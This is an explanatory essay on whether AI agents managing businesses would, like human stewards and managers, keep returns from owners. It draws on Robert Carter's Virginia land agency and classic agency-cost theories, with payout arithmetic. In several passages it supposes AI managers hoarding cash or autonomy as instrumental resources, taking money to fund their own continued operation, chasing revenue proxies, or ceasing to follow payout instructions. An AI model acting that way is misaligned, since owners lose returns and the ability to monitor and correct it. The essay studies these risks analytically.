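# Would AI managers with no personal wants still keep returns from their owners?

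## Stewards who skimmed, and managers who have no household

Economists call it an agency problem when one person owns something, another decides how to use it, and the two may not want the same thing. Most research on it concerns companies, where shareholders own the firm and hired managers run it, but the problem is much older than the company. Landlords who lived far from their estates relied on stewards and land agents to collect the rents and send them on, and some of those agents grew rich doing it. Since late 2024, AI developers have released AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. An AI agent that runs a business has no house to build or children to provide for. Whether its owner would get the money depends on how much of the old problem came from the stewards' own wants and how much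 from the arrangement they worked under.

### A land agent in Virginia

Robert "King" Carter (1663–1732) managed land in Virginia for the Fairfax family, who lived in England. Their estate, the Northern Neck Proprietary, lay between the Rappahannock and Potomac rivers. Settlers who took up land there paid the proprietor a fee and then a small yearly charge called a quit rent. The agent in Virginia made the grants and collected the money. The historian Edmund Berkeley Jr. writes in *Robert King Carter Papers*, his edition of Carter's letters and diary, that in 1695 Carter, then a member of the colony's assembly, led an attack on the proprietor's agents for abusing their position. When one of those agents died in 1701, Lord Fairfax asked a London merchant, Micajah Perry, to suggest a successor, and Carter got the post on Perry's recommendation.

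Soon afterwards two of Carter's friends took title to about 13,500 acres of the proprietary and transferred the land to him. In 1709 he took 912 choice acres in the name of a three-year-old son. *Robert Carter*, a short official biography from the Virginia House of Delegates, puts his gains from this first term, 1702 to 1711, at about 20,000 acres, on top of about £300 a year in salary and fees.

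Lady Fairfax took charge of the estate for her young son in 1710, and her advisers told her it returned too little. She replaced the agency with a lease, under which the tenant would pay a fixed sum of about £425 a year and keep whatever he could collect. Edmund Jenings, a Virginia councillor, took the lease and fell behind on the payments. In 1720 Carter negotiated a lease for himself on much the same terms. The next year Lord Fairfax and his mother's trustee signed the *Power of Attorney from Thomas Lord Fairfax and William Cage*, which gave Carter virtually unlimited authority over the estate, including the right to grant land in their names. In *John Blankenbaker's Germanna History Notes*, the local historian counts 90,000 acres that Carter acquired in 1722 alone, mostly in the names of relatives because he could not easily sell land to himself.

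When Carter died in 1732, his family held some 180,000 acres that it had amassed while he was agent. An English periodical put his estate at about 300,000 acres and £10,000 in money. The Fairfaxes received £5,100 in rent from his second term (twelve years at £425), about half the cash he left. This comparison doesn't show how much he made as agent, because much of the cash may have come from land he inherited and from the fifty or so plantations he ran, worked by hundreds of enslaved people.

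Berkeley calls the patents "quite legal", because an agent or lessee paid fees and quit rents like any other applicant. The owner lost through which land was taken and what was paid for it. Carter learned from his post where the best tracts were, and in 1724 he told his surveyor to leave out barren ground and start new surveys on better land. Four years later, when Thomas Lee, a former deputy in the land office, did the same, Carter wrote that he could "never agree to such a method". The next agent's quit rent was two shillings per hundred acres, so 180,000 acres would bring the owner £180 a year, however good the land was.

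Meanwhile, Carter told the owners in August 1721 that the lease had so far brought him less than £20, and in June 1724 he told Cage that he made no money from it, because tenants paid in cheap tobacco and cheated on the casks. Both statements may well be true, since they concern rents, and his gains were in land. The owners seem to have suspected nothing. In July 1724 Carter thanked Cage for the satisfaction that Cage and Lord Fairfax had expressed with his management. By the usual account, Lord Fairfax learned the size of Carter's fortune from his obituary. Lord Fairfax then gave the agency to a cousin, William Fairfax, who moved to Virginia in 1734, according to the Dictionary of Virginia Biography. Lord Fairfax later settled there himself.

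### What the steward wanted, and what the post allowed

Carter's personal wants explain some of this story. He had five sons when he took the lease, and Berkeley describes his iron determination to leave each a handsome estate. He also built a mansion at Corotoman, his home plantation, and asked his correspondents to find offices for his sons. If he had not cared about heirs and rank, he would have had no reason to put 912 acres in a small child's name.

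Other parts would have been the same whoever held the post. In his *Letter from Robert “King” Carter to William Cage (1724)*, dated 9 July, Carter answered a letter Cage had written on 2 December. The correspondence also shows how little the owner could check, since Cage, in Kent, could not tell whether Jenings owed the estate money or the estate owed him. In the 1724 letter, Carter was claiming £129 from Jenings on the Fairfaxes' behalf because vouchers were missing, and Jenings admitted to £29. A year later, with his *Letter from Robert Carter to William Cage, Esq., July 19, 1725*, Carter sent accounts showing that the proprietor owed Jenings £39 14s.

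Stewards could also use the owner's money until they had to hand it over, even if they did not mean to keep it. Carter got £200 from Jenings by threatening a lawsuit and ordered Perry to pay it to Cage on request, but he asked Cage to wait until Perry had sold a large quantity of Carter's tobacco. Jenings had made a similar plea in 1721, when he sent £400 in bills towards his debt and asked for them to be presented as late as possible.

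Berkeley reports that Jenings and Lee also profited from their years in charge, although he rates Lee a good steward who kept much better land records than his predecessors. In a July 1721 letter, Carter, a rival, accused Thomas Lee of granting himself land after his authority had lapsed, and asked him to pay for it. The pattern suggests that the post itself invited self-dealing. But all these men had families and similar ambitions, so the Virginia record cannot show what a steward without them would have done with the same powers.

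In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) sorts the problems of delegating work to AI agents under headings Cage would have recognized: information asymmetry (the agent knows things the owner does not), discretionary authority, and loyalty. Only loyalty concerns what the agent wants. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

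### Owners, payouts and losses

Here, a firm's owner is the person or group entitled to the income left after all other claims are met. Payout is money the firm distributes to its owners through dividends, share buybacks or withdrawals. Retention is profit the firm keeps as cash or reinvests.

Keeping cash in the firm can be right when it funds projects that earn at least the required return, which is what the owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Free cash flow is the cash left after the firm has funded every such project. Suppose a firm holds £100,000, its owners could earn 8 per cent elsewhere, and its manager has found one worthwhile project, which costs £60,000 and earns 10 per cent. A manager who serves the owners funds the project and pays out the remaining £40,000, which is the free cash flow.

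Skimming means that a manager takes the owner's money for the manager's own use. Carter's land grants were similar but lawful. Capture is broader. It covers any lasting loss of returns to owners that arises because someone or something else decides how the money is used, whether or not the manager benefits. Drift is capture through small decisions to keep or redirect money, each defensible on its own. A proxy is a measure, such as revenue, a test score or a cash balance, that stands in for what the owner wants. The Fairfaxes' fixed rent was a proxy, since they could tell whether £425 had arrived but not what their land was worth.

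### Jensen and Meckling's part-owner

*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, is the best-known formal treatment of the problem, and Kolt calls it the classic paper. An owner who delegates bears an agency cost, which they divide into three parts. The owner spends money on watching the manager. The manager spends money on guarantees of good conduct, such as a bond he forfeits if he misbehaves. Some loss remains after both, because perfect control would cost more than it saved.

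Their main model starts with a founder who owns all of a firm and runs it. He likes both money and perquisites, such as a fine office, gifts to favoured charities, friendly relations with the staff, and a bigger computer than the work requires. While he owns the whole firm, a pound spent on perquisites costs him a pound. Once he has sold half of it, that pound costs him fifty pence and the new shareholders bear the rest, so he spends more on perquisites.

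Jensen and Meckling work this out with indifference curves, but a simple formula gives the same result. Let V be the firm's value with no perquisites, F the spending on them, α the fraction of the firm that the manager owns, and t the strength of his taste for them. Suppose he maximises α(V − F) + t·ln F. An extra pound of perquisites gives him enjoyment worth t/F pounds and lowers the value of his shares by α pounds, so he spends until the two are equal, at F = t/α. If V is £1,000,000 and t is £20,000, a manager who owns the whole firm spends £20,000 on perquisites, one who owns half spends £40,000, and one who owns a tenth spends £200,000.

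Buyers can foresee this and will pay £480,000 for half of a firm they expect to be worth £960,000, so the founder bears the whole £20,000 fall in value. The extra perquisites are worth about £13,900 to him, which leaves him about £6,100 worse off. He would therefore pay anything less than that for an audit or a guarantee that held him to his old habits, which is why managers as well as owners may want monitoring.

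If t is zero, the manager maximises α(V − F). Each pound spent on perquisites lowers his payoff without benefiting him, so he spends nothing on them, whatever the size of his stake. The firm is worth its full £1,000,000, buyers pay £500,000 for half of it, and an audit would prevent no loss.

This is a strong argument for optimism about AI managers, and it applies to more than perks such as office furniture. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably over effort: as a manager's stake falls, he has less reason to go to the trouble of finding new ventures or learning new technology. An AI agent doesn't give up leisure when it works harder. Its owner can have it record every transaction and instruct it to pay out free cash flow each quarter. If the instruction holds, no wealth is diverted to a manager's family, and the owner need only check that the agent is competent.

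But the result holds only for a manager with some stake in the firm, however small, and an AI manager normally has none. When t and α are both zero, the expression is zero for every value of F, so the manager is indifferent between wasting the owner's money and paying it out. In practice, its reason to work for the owner has to come from whatever aim its training and instructions have given it. The owner also has to know that the taste is zero, because an owner who only hopes so will still pay for monitoring.

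### Three meanings of "no personal wants"

People can mean quite different things when they call an AI manager free of personal wants:

- It does not consume. It has no household, no heirs and no use for a mansion.
- It has no pay or career. It draws no salary or bonus, cannot retire on its savings, and does not angle for a better post.
- It has no aims beyond those given by its training and instructions.

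An AI agent can fit the first two descriptions and still have aims. It might buy the bigger computer after all, because more computing power helps with almost any task. Human managers can also keep money they never spend on themselves, which is the subject of Jensen's later theory of free cash flow.

The claim about aims is much harder to establish, since it concerns what training has produced. Even if it is true, the owner is safe only if the given aims match what the owner wants. Kolt uses an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent must report to the user or seek consent along the way, and who is liable for harm. The user also hasn't said when any of the money should come back. An agent that reached $1 million and spent all of it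 on new inventory would have followed the instruction.

### Four ways to lose the money

An owner's returns could go missing under an AI manager by four routes.

Taking, in which money leaves the firm for the manager's own purposes, is the route closest to Carter's. A manager that neither consumes nor draws pay lacks the usual motives for it, so an AI manager would take money only if it had an aim of its own, such as paying for its continued operation.

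Hoarding means keeping more cash in the firm than its projects need. A manager can hoard without wanting money for its own sake, because a larger balance makes most goals easier to reach and failure less likely. Gathering resources for such reasons is called instrumental accumulation.

A manager who over-expands spends the firm's money on projects that earn less than the required return. Economists call growth beyond the size that is best for a firm's owners "empire building", and they usually attribute it to the manager's pride or pay. An AI manager instructed to grow the business could over-expand without either motive.

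Misdirected effort means pursuing a proxy at the expense of what it stands for, as when a manager told to raise revenue sells at a loss. It is easy to confuse with honest bad judgement, in which the manager aims at the owner's return but guesses wrong. Better information would correct the bad guess, but it would only help a manager chasing revenue to sell more at a loss.

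## Why managers keep money they do not spend on themselves

In Jensen and Meckling's 1976 model, the manager costs his owners money because he likes perquisites, and he would cost them nothing if he stopped liking them. Other economists have described managers who may live modestly but still cost their owners a great deal by running a firm that is too big or pays out too little. Many of these theories start from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 observation that shareholders owned large American companies but salaried executives increasingly controlled them.

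### Baumol's sales maximiser

One of the first formal theories of this kind grew out of letters between the economists William Baumol and John Kenneth Galbraith, which Chirat (2020) reconstructs from the archives in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*. In January 1958 Baumol sent Galbraith a draft arguing that the managers of large firms try to maximise sales revenue. Galbraith replied within a week that the draft contradicted itself, because Baumol's managers cared about sales when they set prices and about profits when they chose investments. Baumol conceded that managers could not put both first. He settled on a theory in which managers maximise sales revenue as long as profit stays above some minimum acceptable level, which he published in an article that August and in his 1959 book *Business Behavior, Value and Growth*.

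Suppose a firm can sell q thousand units at a price of 100 − q pounds, and each unit costs £40 to make. Its profit in thousands of pounds is 60q − q², which is greatest at q = 30, so an owner who ran the firm himself would sell 30,000 units at £70 and make £900,000. Revenue is 100q − q², which rises until q = 50. If the minimum acceptable profit is £800,000, Baumol's manager cuts the price to £60 and sells 40,000 units. The extra 10,000 units add £300,000 to revenue but cost £400,000 to make, so the owner's profit falls by £100,000 to the minimum. With no minimum, the manager would sell 50,000 units and make £500,000.

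Baumol thought managers favored sales for commercial and personal reasons. Falling sales reduce a firm's market power and put off its customers, retailers and lenders. Managers' pay, and the range of activities they control, also depend more directly on the firm's size than on its profit. Pay would not motivate an AI manager that draws none. The commercial reasons could apply to any manager, but a manager with no other reason to favor sales would stop expanding once further sales no longer added to later profit.

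That leaves the owner's instructions as a possible cause. An owner who tells an AI agent to maximise revenue while keeping profit above £800,000 has given it Baumol's problem, and the agent will sell 40,000 units if it follows the instruction. Revenue is a tempting proxy because it is easy to measure and responds quickly. It is unclear whether human managers behave as Baumol supposed. Hall's 1967 study of 99 American corporations, reviewed in *Contemporary theory of firm growth*, found no support for his hypothesis. But that offers little reassurance about software that follows its instructions.

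### Marris's growth maximiser

Robin Marris, a British economist, replaced sales with growth in Baumol's idea, first in a 1963 article and then in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964). His managers maximise the rate at which demand for the firm's products and its supply of capital can grow together. Koutsoyiannis (1975), a textbook writer, lists two constraints on them: the size and skill of the management team, and finance, which is limited by the managers' wish to keep their jobs.

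Managers face a financial limit on how much profit they can retain. Retained profit pays for growth, but growth becomes more expensive as the firm enters weaker markets. If managers retain too much for too little return, the share price falls, and a buyer can acquire the firm cheaply and dismiss them.

Suppose, for example, that a firm growing at g per cent a year earns 20 − g²/5 pounds of profit on every £100 of capital. If it does not borrow, it must retain g pounds per £100 to grow at that rate, and it pays out the rest. If the required return is 10 per cent, the shares are worth the payout divided by (10 − g) per cent.

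| Yearly growth | Profit per £100 of capital | Retained | Paid out | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | £18.20 | £3.00 | £15.20 | £217 |
| 6 per cent | £12.80 | £6.00 | £6.80 | £170 |

Growth of about 3 per cent is best for the owners. If the managers think a buyer would step in once the shares fell below £170, they will grow at 6 per cent. At that rate they retain nearly half the profit instead of about a sixth, and the shares are worth over a fifth less. As Chirat notes, the economist Carl Kaysen concluded in 1965 that managers who maximise growth will usually retain more and pay lower dividends than managers who maximise profit.

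Why would anyone prefer the second row? In a 1973 letter Galbraith gave the usual answer, that growth brings managers higher salaries, more perquisites and easier promotion. An AI manager gets none of these. But in *The New Industrial State* (1967) he had also stressed autonomy. Low earnings or losses invite outsiders to interfere, while earnings above a safe level add little to the managers' freedom and go to the stockholders. A manager could want autonomy without having any use for money, if freedom from interference helped it to complete its task. (This would be a form of instrumental accumulation, with independence as the resource.)

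The restraint in Marris's theory also depends on a human motive. In the example, only the fear of dismissal stops the managers at 6 per cent. An AI manager with the same goal and no concern for its own position would go on to about 7.8 per cent, where the firm retains all its profit and the owners receive nothing. But an owner who notices that something is wrong can replace software much more easily than a hostile buyer can replace a board.

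### Williamson's expense preference

Oliver Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior*, also from 1964, assumed that managers were often in effective control of firms and maximised their own utility, as he later explained in *Microanalytic Business History*. He assumed they valued profit, but also staff, pay and perks beyond what was needed to keep them in their posts, and investment that they could direct as they pleased. He called this "expense preference", and Williamson (1972) builds it into explicit utility functions. Managers with this preference enjoy some costs, so they do not regard every pound of cost as a pound lost.

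The constraint resembles Baumol's. In the theory, as summarised in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion* (Koutsoyiannis, 1975), shareholders and the financial markets require a minimum profit, paid out as dividends, and managers who miss it risk losing their jobs. When profits exceed the minimum, managers have room to hire. Williamson observed that at some companies with volatile demand, white-collar employment varies more over the business cycle than blue-collar employment, as we would expect if managers hired office staff for their own reasons when profits allowed and cut them when profits fell.

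Mueller explains in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations* that custom, and to some extent law, gives reported profit to the stockholders, so managers have to take their share in a form that looks like a legitimate operating expense. An AI manager can't own the profits either, but it also has no evident reason to want a share, so pay and perks drop out of Williamson's utility function. It could still run more software agents than the work requires and leave the owner with the computing bill, but nothing in the theory explains why it would. Of the theories from this period, expense preference depends most on human tastes.

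Williamson later played down these arguments about large firms after reading Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure*, a history of how companies such as Du Pont split into divisions under a general office. The office monitored each division and moved cash towards the ones that earned most, so the company worked like a miniature capital market. An owner could copy this with AI agents by having one run the business and another set its budget. This should help when money sits in the wrong division. However, the general office also decides whether cash leaves the firm, and its managers may have reasons to keep it.

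### Jensen on spare cash

Jensen (1986) took up that question in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*. His argument starts with firms that have a lot of free cash flow, often because they face little competition or because what they sell was once much scarcer than it is now. His main case is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then consumption fell. The companies had too many reserves and refineries, but their existing assets still earned high profits even though new ones were unprofitable. In 1984 the ten largest had combined cash flows of $48.5 billion.

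Managers in this position can pay the money out, invest it in poor projects or let the organisation waste it. The oil companies continued to spend heavily on exploration that earned less than the required return. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon an office-equipment maker. Jensen attributes the poor results partly to bad luck and partly to this lack of expertise.

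The loss may not appear in the accounts. If the manager of the firm with £40,000 of free cash flow invests that money at 3 per cent, the firm reports an extra £1,200 a year. But to owners who require 8 per cent, a permanent income of £1,200 is worth only £15,000, so they have lost £25,000.

Jensen gives several reasons why managers hold on to such cash, and only some of them need a human career:

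- **Control over resources.** Payouts reduce the resources that managers command, and so reduce their power. This does not need a career.
- **Avoiding scrutiny.** A firm that has paid out its cash must go to investors for the next project, and they will examine it. They may also refuse or charge a high price. This does not need a career.
- **Pay tied to size.** Managers' pay rises with growth in sales. This needs a career.
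- **Promotions.** Many firms reward middle managers with promotion more than with yearly bonuses, so they have to grow to create new posts. This needs a career.
- **Jobs lost in retrenchment.** Cancelling projects threatens the people who work on them, and they resist. This needs a career.

The last three would not apply to an AI manager itself. But if it ran a company with human staff, its middle managers would still want promotion, its project teams would still defend their projects, and it would get much of its information from them.

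The first two reasons don't require the manager to enjoy anything. Jensen cites a 1984 study of 12 large American firms in which Gordon Donaldson concluded that managers were maximising "corporate wealth", meaning the cash, credit and other purchasing power that management could use for strategic purposes. An AI agent told to keep a business alive could accumulate the same wealth purely as a safeguard, since lenders may turn it away in a bad quarter.

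Mueller's account of power suggests a limit to this. He imagines an armed robber who is a programmed robot, and a victim who knows exactly how it will respond to each choice. He argues that the robot has no power of command, because the victim makes the only decision and the robot carries out its programme. Power, he thinks, comes from the other side's uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an AI manager with a payout rule that the owner knows and can rely on has no power over the owner, however much cash it holds. It gains some power once the owner cannot predict whether the rule will hold. Kolt doubts whether people can interpret the decisions of AI agents, which suggests that this will be common.

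For human managers, Jensen's main remedy is debt, because managers can go back on a promised dividend, but lenders can take a firm that misses its payments to bankruptcy court. The problem he described is large, because firms that have reached the stage of distributing cash dominate the public equity markets by value or by earnings, according to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 paper.

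### Stulz's managers, who value investment

In 1990, the financial economist René Stulz built a model of the free cash flow problem. Its only assumption about managers' motives is that they value investment and will invest as much as they can. Stulz attributed this to the perquisites that come with investment, but his results would be the same if managers valued investment for any other reason.

The manager's shareholders are scattered, and they see neither the firm's cash flow nor its investments. He always tells them he is short of money for good projects. Since he would say this whether or not it was true, they have no reason to believe him, even when it is true. The firm therefore invests too much when cash is plentiful and too little when it is scarce.

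The same firm has £60,000 of projects that earn 10 per cent and any number that earn 3 per cent. In a year with £100,000 of cash, the manager invests all of it, and the owners lose the £25,000 calculated above. In a year with £30,000, he asks for another £30,000, but the owners refuse because he has made such requests before. He has to drop £30,000 of projects that would have been worth £37,500, so the owners lose £7,500. Giving him a larger allowance every year would prevent the second loss but increase the first.

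Stulz's assumption may fit an AI agent told to grow a firm better than it fits most people. A human manager can tire of expansion or take pride in a high dividend. An agent that pursues growth as instructed would do neither, and paying money out would do nothing for its goal. Its requests for capital would be sincere, because there is nearly always another project that would make the firm bigger. But the owner could not tell from those requests whether the project would earn the required return.

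With full transaction records, an AI manager's owner would have an advantage over Stulz's shareholders, because he could add money to the firm in a poor year and withdraw the surplus in a good one. If the agent also paid out its free cash flow when instructed, it would no longer have the desire to invest that Stulz's managers have, and the owner's money would depend on how well the agent forecast each project's earnings.

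### Hubris

Human managers who sincerely try to serve their shareholders can still lose them money by trusting their own estimates too much. Roll (1986) proposed this as an explanation of why firms pay more than the market price to buy other firms, in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in MA* summarises the idea as competition between bidders combined with errors in valuation.

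Suppose a company has a market value of £100 million and is worth exactly that to any buyer. Five firms estimate its value at £80 million, £90 million, £100 million, £110 million and £120 million. The first three see no gain and stay out. The other two bid against each other until the price passes £110 million and one drops out. The winner believes it has made nearly £10 million, but its shareholders have lost slightly more than £10 million. The low estimates were just as wrong as the high ones but did no harm because they never led to a purchase.

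A bidder who understood this would distrust any estimate far above the market price. Roll thought managers often fail to learn the lesson because most make only a few such bids in a career. An AI manager might do better, since its owner could compare thousands of its forecasts with what happened and correct for the bias. But even a manager without vanity will be disappointed on average if its estimates are imperfect and it acts on the most promising ones without discounting them, whether it is choosing a takeover or a new product.

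Overconfidence can also lead to hoarding cash. A manager who overrates his firm's prospects will think investors undervalue its shares, so he will be reluctant to sell new ones to pay for his plans. He will prefer to keep cash for the next opportunity, and he will believe this is good for the owners.

### The quiet life

Managers may also lose their owners money by doing too little. In 1935 the economist John Hicks remarked that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A manager who is sheltered from competition may put off closing a failing plant, confronting a supplier or entering a new market, because these mean work and conflict. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan later tested this idea on American companies. If the idea is right, old plants stay open and few new ones appear, which is nearly the opposite of empire building.

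Effort and conflict deter only a manager who minds them, so the theory in its original form should not apply to an AI agent. But training could produce similar behavior. Developers have good reason to make agents wary of drastic steps that nobody asked for, and a general preference for reversible actions would affect payouts as well as closures. A firm cannot easily recall a dividend, but it can spend retained cash later. An agent with this preference might therefore hold the cash each quarter while it waits for clearer instructions, without wanting the money.

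### Which motives survive

The table lists the owner's instructions separately from the manager's own motives, because an instruction can bring back behaviour that would otherwise disappear when the manager has no household. Jensen's reasons take up two rows.

| Theory | The manager's motive | Does it survive without consumption or a career? | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumol's sales maximiser | Pay and reach that depend on sales | No, but a revenue target has the same effect | High sales, with profit close to the minimum |
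| Marris's growth maximiser | Pay, status and security in a larger firm | No, but an instruction to grow has the same effect, without the fear of takeover | Fast expansion and small payouts |
| Williamson's expense preference | Staff, perks and favoured projects | Mostly no | Overheads that swell in good years |
| Jensen: control and scrutiny | Freedom to act without asking investors for money | Yes, if cash helps with the manager's task | Large balances or low-return projects, and few requests for new capital |
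| Jensen: pay, promotions and jobs | Personal advancement and security | No for an AI manager, yes for its human staff | New posts, and resistance to closures |
| Stulz's investing manager | Investment valued for itself | Yes, if the goal is growth | A new project for every spare pound, and constant requests for more |
| Roll's hubris | None; the manager overrates its own estimates | Yes | Purchases above the market price, and forecasts that results fail to match |
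| Quiet life | Dislike of effort and conflict | No, unless training produces a similar caution | Few closures, few new ventures and a growing bank balance |

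## What skimming and never paying out each cost an owner

Most of the motives a manager could still have without a household to support would lead it to keep money in the firm, and few would lead it to skim any. Keeping money in the firm may cost the owner nothing, or it may cost far more than a manager who skims a tenth of the profits every year. The cost depends on what the retained money earns and how much of it the owner eventually gets.

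### Miller and Modigliani's result, and the correction

In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani argued that a firm's payout policy does not affect its value. They held the firm's investments fixed and assumed that there were no taxes, that investors knew as much as managers, and that anyone could trade shares freely at the market price. Suppose a firm pays its owners £40,000 and then sells £40,000 of new shares to replace the money. The firm is worth the same as before, but new shareholders own £40,000 of it. The old owners' shares are worth £40,000 less, and the cash they received makes up the difference. The usual comparison, used in Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood*, is to a pizza, which doesn't get bigger when it is cut into twelve slices instead of six.

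Holding investment fixed is a strong assumption. A firm that puts £40,000 in the bank instead of paying it out has changed what it owns, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The financial economists Harry DeAngelo and Linda DeAngelo (2006) pointed out in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* that the assumptions together require every firm to pay out all its free cash flow. Miller and Modigliani had compared different ways of paying everything out, but had not considered a firm that kept the money.

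Once firms can retain cash, owners need to receive the full present value of the free cash flow at some time in the firm's life. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, explain how much freedom this leaves over the timing of payouts. If a firm invests £40,000 for ten years at the owners' required return of 8 per cent and then pays out everything, the owners receive about £86,400. That is worth £40,000 today, because they could have earned the same return themselves. Magni, in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, objects that retention itself was never the problem, since dividend policy is still irrelevant if the retained money earns enough. The two papers seem to me closer than their titles suggest, because in both the outcome depends on what happens to the money after it is retained.

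The theorem had made dividends seem optional. Fischer Black (1976), in *Dividend Puzzle*, suggested that a company that pays no dividends might be showing confidence in its opportunities, and that its shareholders could end up better off. That can be true for decades but not for ever, because if a share will never bring its holder any cash from the company, its price depends entirely on the hope of selling it to someone else.

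DeAngelo and Karpoff argue that an owner whose manager pays out too little cannot make up the shortfall by selling a few shares whenever she needs money. Buyers who understand the firm will pay only for what it will eventually distribute, so the price already reflects the shortfall. A buyer who could dismiss the manager would pay more, and Aivazian and Callen (2023) base an objection on this in *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance*. If bargaining cost nothing, they argue, somebody would always take over a firm that was wasting its cash, so bad payout policies would never last. DeAngelo and Karpoff accept the conclusion but answer that it concerns which policy a firm ends up with, and that some policies are still worse than others. For the owner of a business run by an AI agent, bargaining may take very little effort, since she can change the instruction if she knows that she needs to.

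### A thief and a poor investor compared

Take a firm that will earn £100 next year, with an owner whose required return is 8 per cent. Call the profit E, the required return k, the share of profit retained b, and the yearly return on reinvested money r. The owner's first payout is E(1 − b). The retained money, bE, adds r × bE to the following year's profit, so profit and payouts both grow at the rate br. The value today of payouts that grow at that rate for ever is

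V = E(1 − b) / (k − br)

as long as br is smaller than k. The figures in the table are illustrations and describe no actual firm.

| | Pays out everything (b = 0) | Retains half (b = 0.5) | Retains nine-tenths (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests at 8 per cent | £1,250 | £1,250 | £1,250 |
| Reinvests at 5 per cent | £1,250 | £909 | £286 |
| Reinvests at 8 per cent, with a 2 per cent yearly chance that the owner loses the claim | £1,000 | £833 | £357 |

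When the firm earns 8 per cent on what it reinvests, the share of earnings it retains makes no difference to the owner. A manager who retains nine-tenths pays out only £10 in the first year, but the payouts then grow by 7.2 per cent a year, which is just enough to make up for the wait.

A steward who takes 10 per cent of the profit for ever and pays out the rest leaves the owner £90 a year, worth £1,125, so the theft costs her £125. An honest manager who retains half the profit and reinvests it at 5 per cent costs her £341, as much as a skim of about 27 per cent. If he retains nine-tenths, the loss equals that from a 77 per cent skim. Each pound reinvested at 5 per cent brings in 5p a year, which is worth only 62½p to an owner who requires 8 per cent, and he reinvests more of the profit every year.

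If the manager retains half the profits, reinvesting them at 7.1 per cent instead of 8 costs the owner as much as the 10 per cent skim. If he retains nine-tenths, reinvesting at 7.9 per cent costs her as much. An owner would struggle to detect a gap of a tenth of a percentage point in a firm's results, but she would almost certainly notice if a tenth of the profits were missing.

The formula assumes that the manager never changes his policy, so it overstates the owner's loss if he later pays out more. If he retains half the profit at 5 per cent for ten years and then pays out everything, the claim is worth £1,111, about what the thief leaves. The comparison reverses if he invests well. With half the profit reinvested at 10 per cent, the claim is worth £1,667, or £1,500 after a 10 per cent skim, so the owner would be right to prefer a thief who invests well to an honest manager who has run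 out of good investments.

Cash needs more care, because it is less risky than the business and so has a lower required return. If a bank pays the firm 3 per cent and would pay the owner 3 per cent too, money in the firm's account costs her nothing until someone misuses it or it fails to come out. That is a real danger, and DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2008), in *Corporate Payout Policy*, rank the timing of payouts just behind their total value in importance, because timing determines how much money managers have at their disposal at each point.

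### Waiting for the money

If b is 1, the owner receives nothing in any year and her claim is worth nothing, even though the firm's yearly profit, growing at 8 per cent, would rise from £100 to about £4,700 over fifty years. The formula still gives £1,250 at b = 0.99, so the value seems to fall straight from that figure to zero when the manager stops paying out the last 1 per cent of profit.

The time she has to wait shows the cost more clearly. When the firm pays out everything, half of the £1,250 reaches her in the first nine years. At b = 0.5 it takes 18 years, at b = 0.9 it takes 93, and at b = 0.99 it takes more than nine centuries. An owner in that last position has effectively lost the firm, even though she keeps full rights over it.

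In the meantime something may go wrong with the claim. She could lose a lawsuit, a government could change the law, or an AI manager could stop following its payout instruction. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of this each year. Money she has already received is safe, but money in the firm would have to earn about 10 per cent to make up for the risk, so k rises to about 10 per cent while r stays at 8. The drop from £1,250 to £1,000 in the table comes from the risk itself, and no payout policy could prevent it. The further drops, to £833 and £357, come from waiting. The firm's projects do as well as before, so a manager judged on them would look blameless.

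### What an owner would find in the accounts

Consider the thief and the poor investor again, and suppose that each takes over a firm with £1,250 of capital. After ten years their records would look like this (again as an illustration):

| After ten years | Manager skims 10 per cent | Manager retains half and reinvests at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit, from £100 at the start | £100 | £128 |
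| Capital, from £1,250 at the start | £1,250 | £1,810 |
| Total paid to the owner | £900 | £560 |
| Money that nobody can account for | £100 | None |

An auditor can detect skimming by matching payments against invoices, goods and bank statements, because £10 leaves the firm each year and nothing comes in for it. The thief can hide this with false invoices, but he has to keep producing them. A manager who never pays out leaves no such discrepancy, because every pound is still in the firm and every purchase has a genuine receipt. Profit also sets a record each year, so an owner who looked only at growth would give this manager a bonus, although he has paid her £340 less than the thief did.

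An owner could catch him by checking the return on new investment. Profit has risen by £28 on £560 of retained money, a return of 5 per cent. The return on all the firm's capital is a much weaker sign, because it averages the poor new business with the good old one. It has slipped only from 8 per cent to 7.1 over ten years. Even the 5 per cent may overstate his results. If the old business would have earned £10 more without any new money, perhaps because prices rose, then the £560 has brought in only £18, or about 3 per cent. The figure can also understate his results, since a factory or a new product may take years to become profitable.

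Another useful figure is the total paid out since the start, minus any new money from the owner, as a share of total profit. Here it is 50 per cent, against 90 per cent under the thief. A low figure proves little about a young firm with plenty of good projects, and DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner note that payouts mostly come when successful firms mature. It means more when the firm has grown on its own past profits, which accountants record as earned equity. In *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004) found that the proportion of public industrial firms paying dividends is high where earned equity makes up much of total equity, and close to zero where it makes up little or none. They also calculated that 25 large dividend payers would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, 51 per cent of their assets, if they had never paid dividends.

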